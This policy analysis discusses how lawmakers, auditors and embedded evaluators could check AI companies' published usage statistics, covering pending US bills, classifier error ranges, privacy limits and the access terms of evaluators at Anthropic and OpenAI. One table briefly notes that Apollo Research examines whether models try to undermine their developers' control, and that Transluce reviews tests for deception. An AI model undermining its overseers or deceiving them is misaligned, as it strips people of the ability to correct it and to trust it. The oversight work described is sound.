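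Congress had three main bills before it in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the checking:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Independent organisations would carry out the checks.
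- The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three seems to require a usage distribution, judging by published summaries. *Frontier Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan), which describes the July version, lists a public report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The added transparency could include usage figures if the final text or the regulator required them.

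Lawmakers could get much of the missing evidence with a small addition to SB 53, which already makes developers list a model's intended uses before release. If developers also had to report each listed use's share of users, messages and computing power a year later, anybody could compare the intended uses with the actual ones.

### Getting better evidence

Companies currently decide what usage data to publish. When OpenAI (2026) introduced Signals in February, it presented the statistics as a guide for workers, teachers, researchers and policymakers, "so decisions can focus on facts rather than guesswork". It described decisions that other people make, such as where to spend money on training, but didn't discuss using the data to decide what OpenAI itself should release.

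Standardizing categories of use would be the easiest improvement. Companies could agree on perhaps ten, including tutoring, health, science, emotional support and entertainment, and report the number of users, messages and tokens in each. They would also need a shared set of public conversations that people had already labelled, so that each company could show how its classifier handles the same text. A short list will fit some products badly. For example, nearly all use of a programming tool might fall into one category, so companies would still need their own finer categories.

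Dividing usage data into finer categories reduces users' privacy. Suppose a company samples 1 million messages a month, 100,000 of them about health, and sorts the health messages into 50 conditions and 20 countries. That makes 1,000 groups with an average of 100 messages each. If each published group had to contain at least 100 users, most of the table would be blank. The company could publish the broad figures and show the detailed ones to an evaluator who has agreed to keep them confidential.

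Harm rates would be more useful for deployment decisions than another breakdown by topic. Each rate should come with a range that includes classifier error, because a range based on sampling error alone makes the figure look far too certain. For instance, a company might report that between 0.02% and 0.15% of users have a certain kind of harmful conversation each week. The first company to publish such a range may get bad headlines that a competitor avoids by measuring nothing. That is a good reason to impose a legal duty to publish on all large developers at the same time.

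Independent panels don't rely on a company to decide what to count, but volunteers still choose which conversations to share. The panels are also too small to measure the rarest harms precisely. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the Rutgers panel's 3.4 million conversations would contain about 34 cases. Even if the researchers found them all, the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about a third. For ordinary uses, a panel is an excellent check on a company's figures, but Rutgers publishes only totals, so other researchers can't easily check the panel's own figures.

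Transparency indices, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index started at Stanford, score companies on what they disclose. An index can embarrass a company into publishing something, but it usually gives credit for disclosure, not accuracy. If it awarded a point for "publishes usage statistics", a vague pie chart might earn the same point as a full dataset with the classifier's instructions. Separate points for stating the definition, the exclusions and the error range would be harder to earn with a vague disclosure.

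Of these proposals, only access to the logs could let outsiders check whether a company's own figures are right. In 2026, Anthropic let outside groups ask questions through its tool, but this was only partial access because Anthropic still ran the analysis.

### Can the new evaluators check usage figures?

The evaluators at OpenAI can't do so under the terms announced so far. METR might be able to at Anthropic if the company agreed.

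In October, Anthropic began giving METR access that *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as "employee-like". Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data.

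METR's task is to assess risk, and its announced role does not include checking usage statistics. Its first results also show that an evaluator may have to leave out important evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the information could help other developers move faster.

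The same reasoning could apply to some usage data. Anthropic considers computing information, for example, commercially sensitive. A company might therefore let an evaluator confirm the share of messages about science but withhold the share of computing power used for it, the figure needed to test the case for building more data centres.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, whose work Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out in detail. Their first assessments concern models during training and internal use:

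| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of study, none of which is customers' use of ChatGPT. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* mentions access to a large number of transcripts, but these come from training and evaluation runs. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't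 be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive than he had promised.

The rules on publication could also hinder a usage check. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee mentioned that the company had widened its definition of tutoring just before reporting a rise in tutoring, an evaluator under those rules would have to find the old instructions or ask OpenAI to confirm the change before publishing it. But Apollo may report that OpenAI refused, which gives the company some reason to cooperate.

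According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could also check usage figures without reading anyone's conversations. An auditor could write its own definition of tutoring, have the company's system apply it to 10,000 randomly chosen messages, and compare the result with the published share. If the company had reported 10% and the auditor got 7%, chance could not explain the difference, because the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. The auditor could then examine the definitions, the sampling and the list of excluded accounts, and publish the reason for the gap without revealing customer data.
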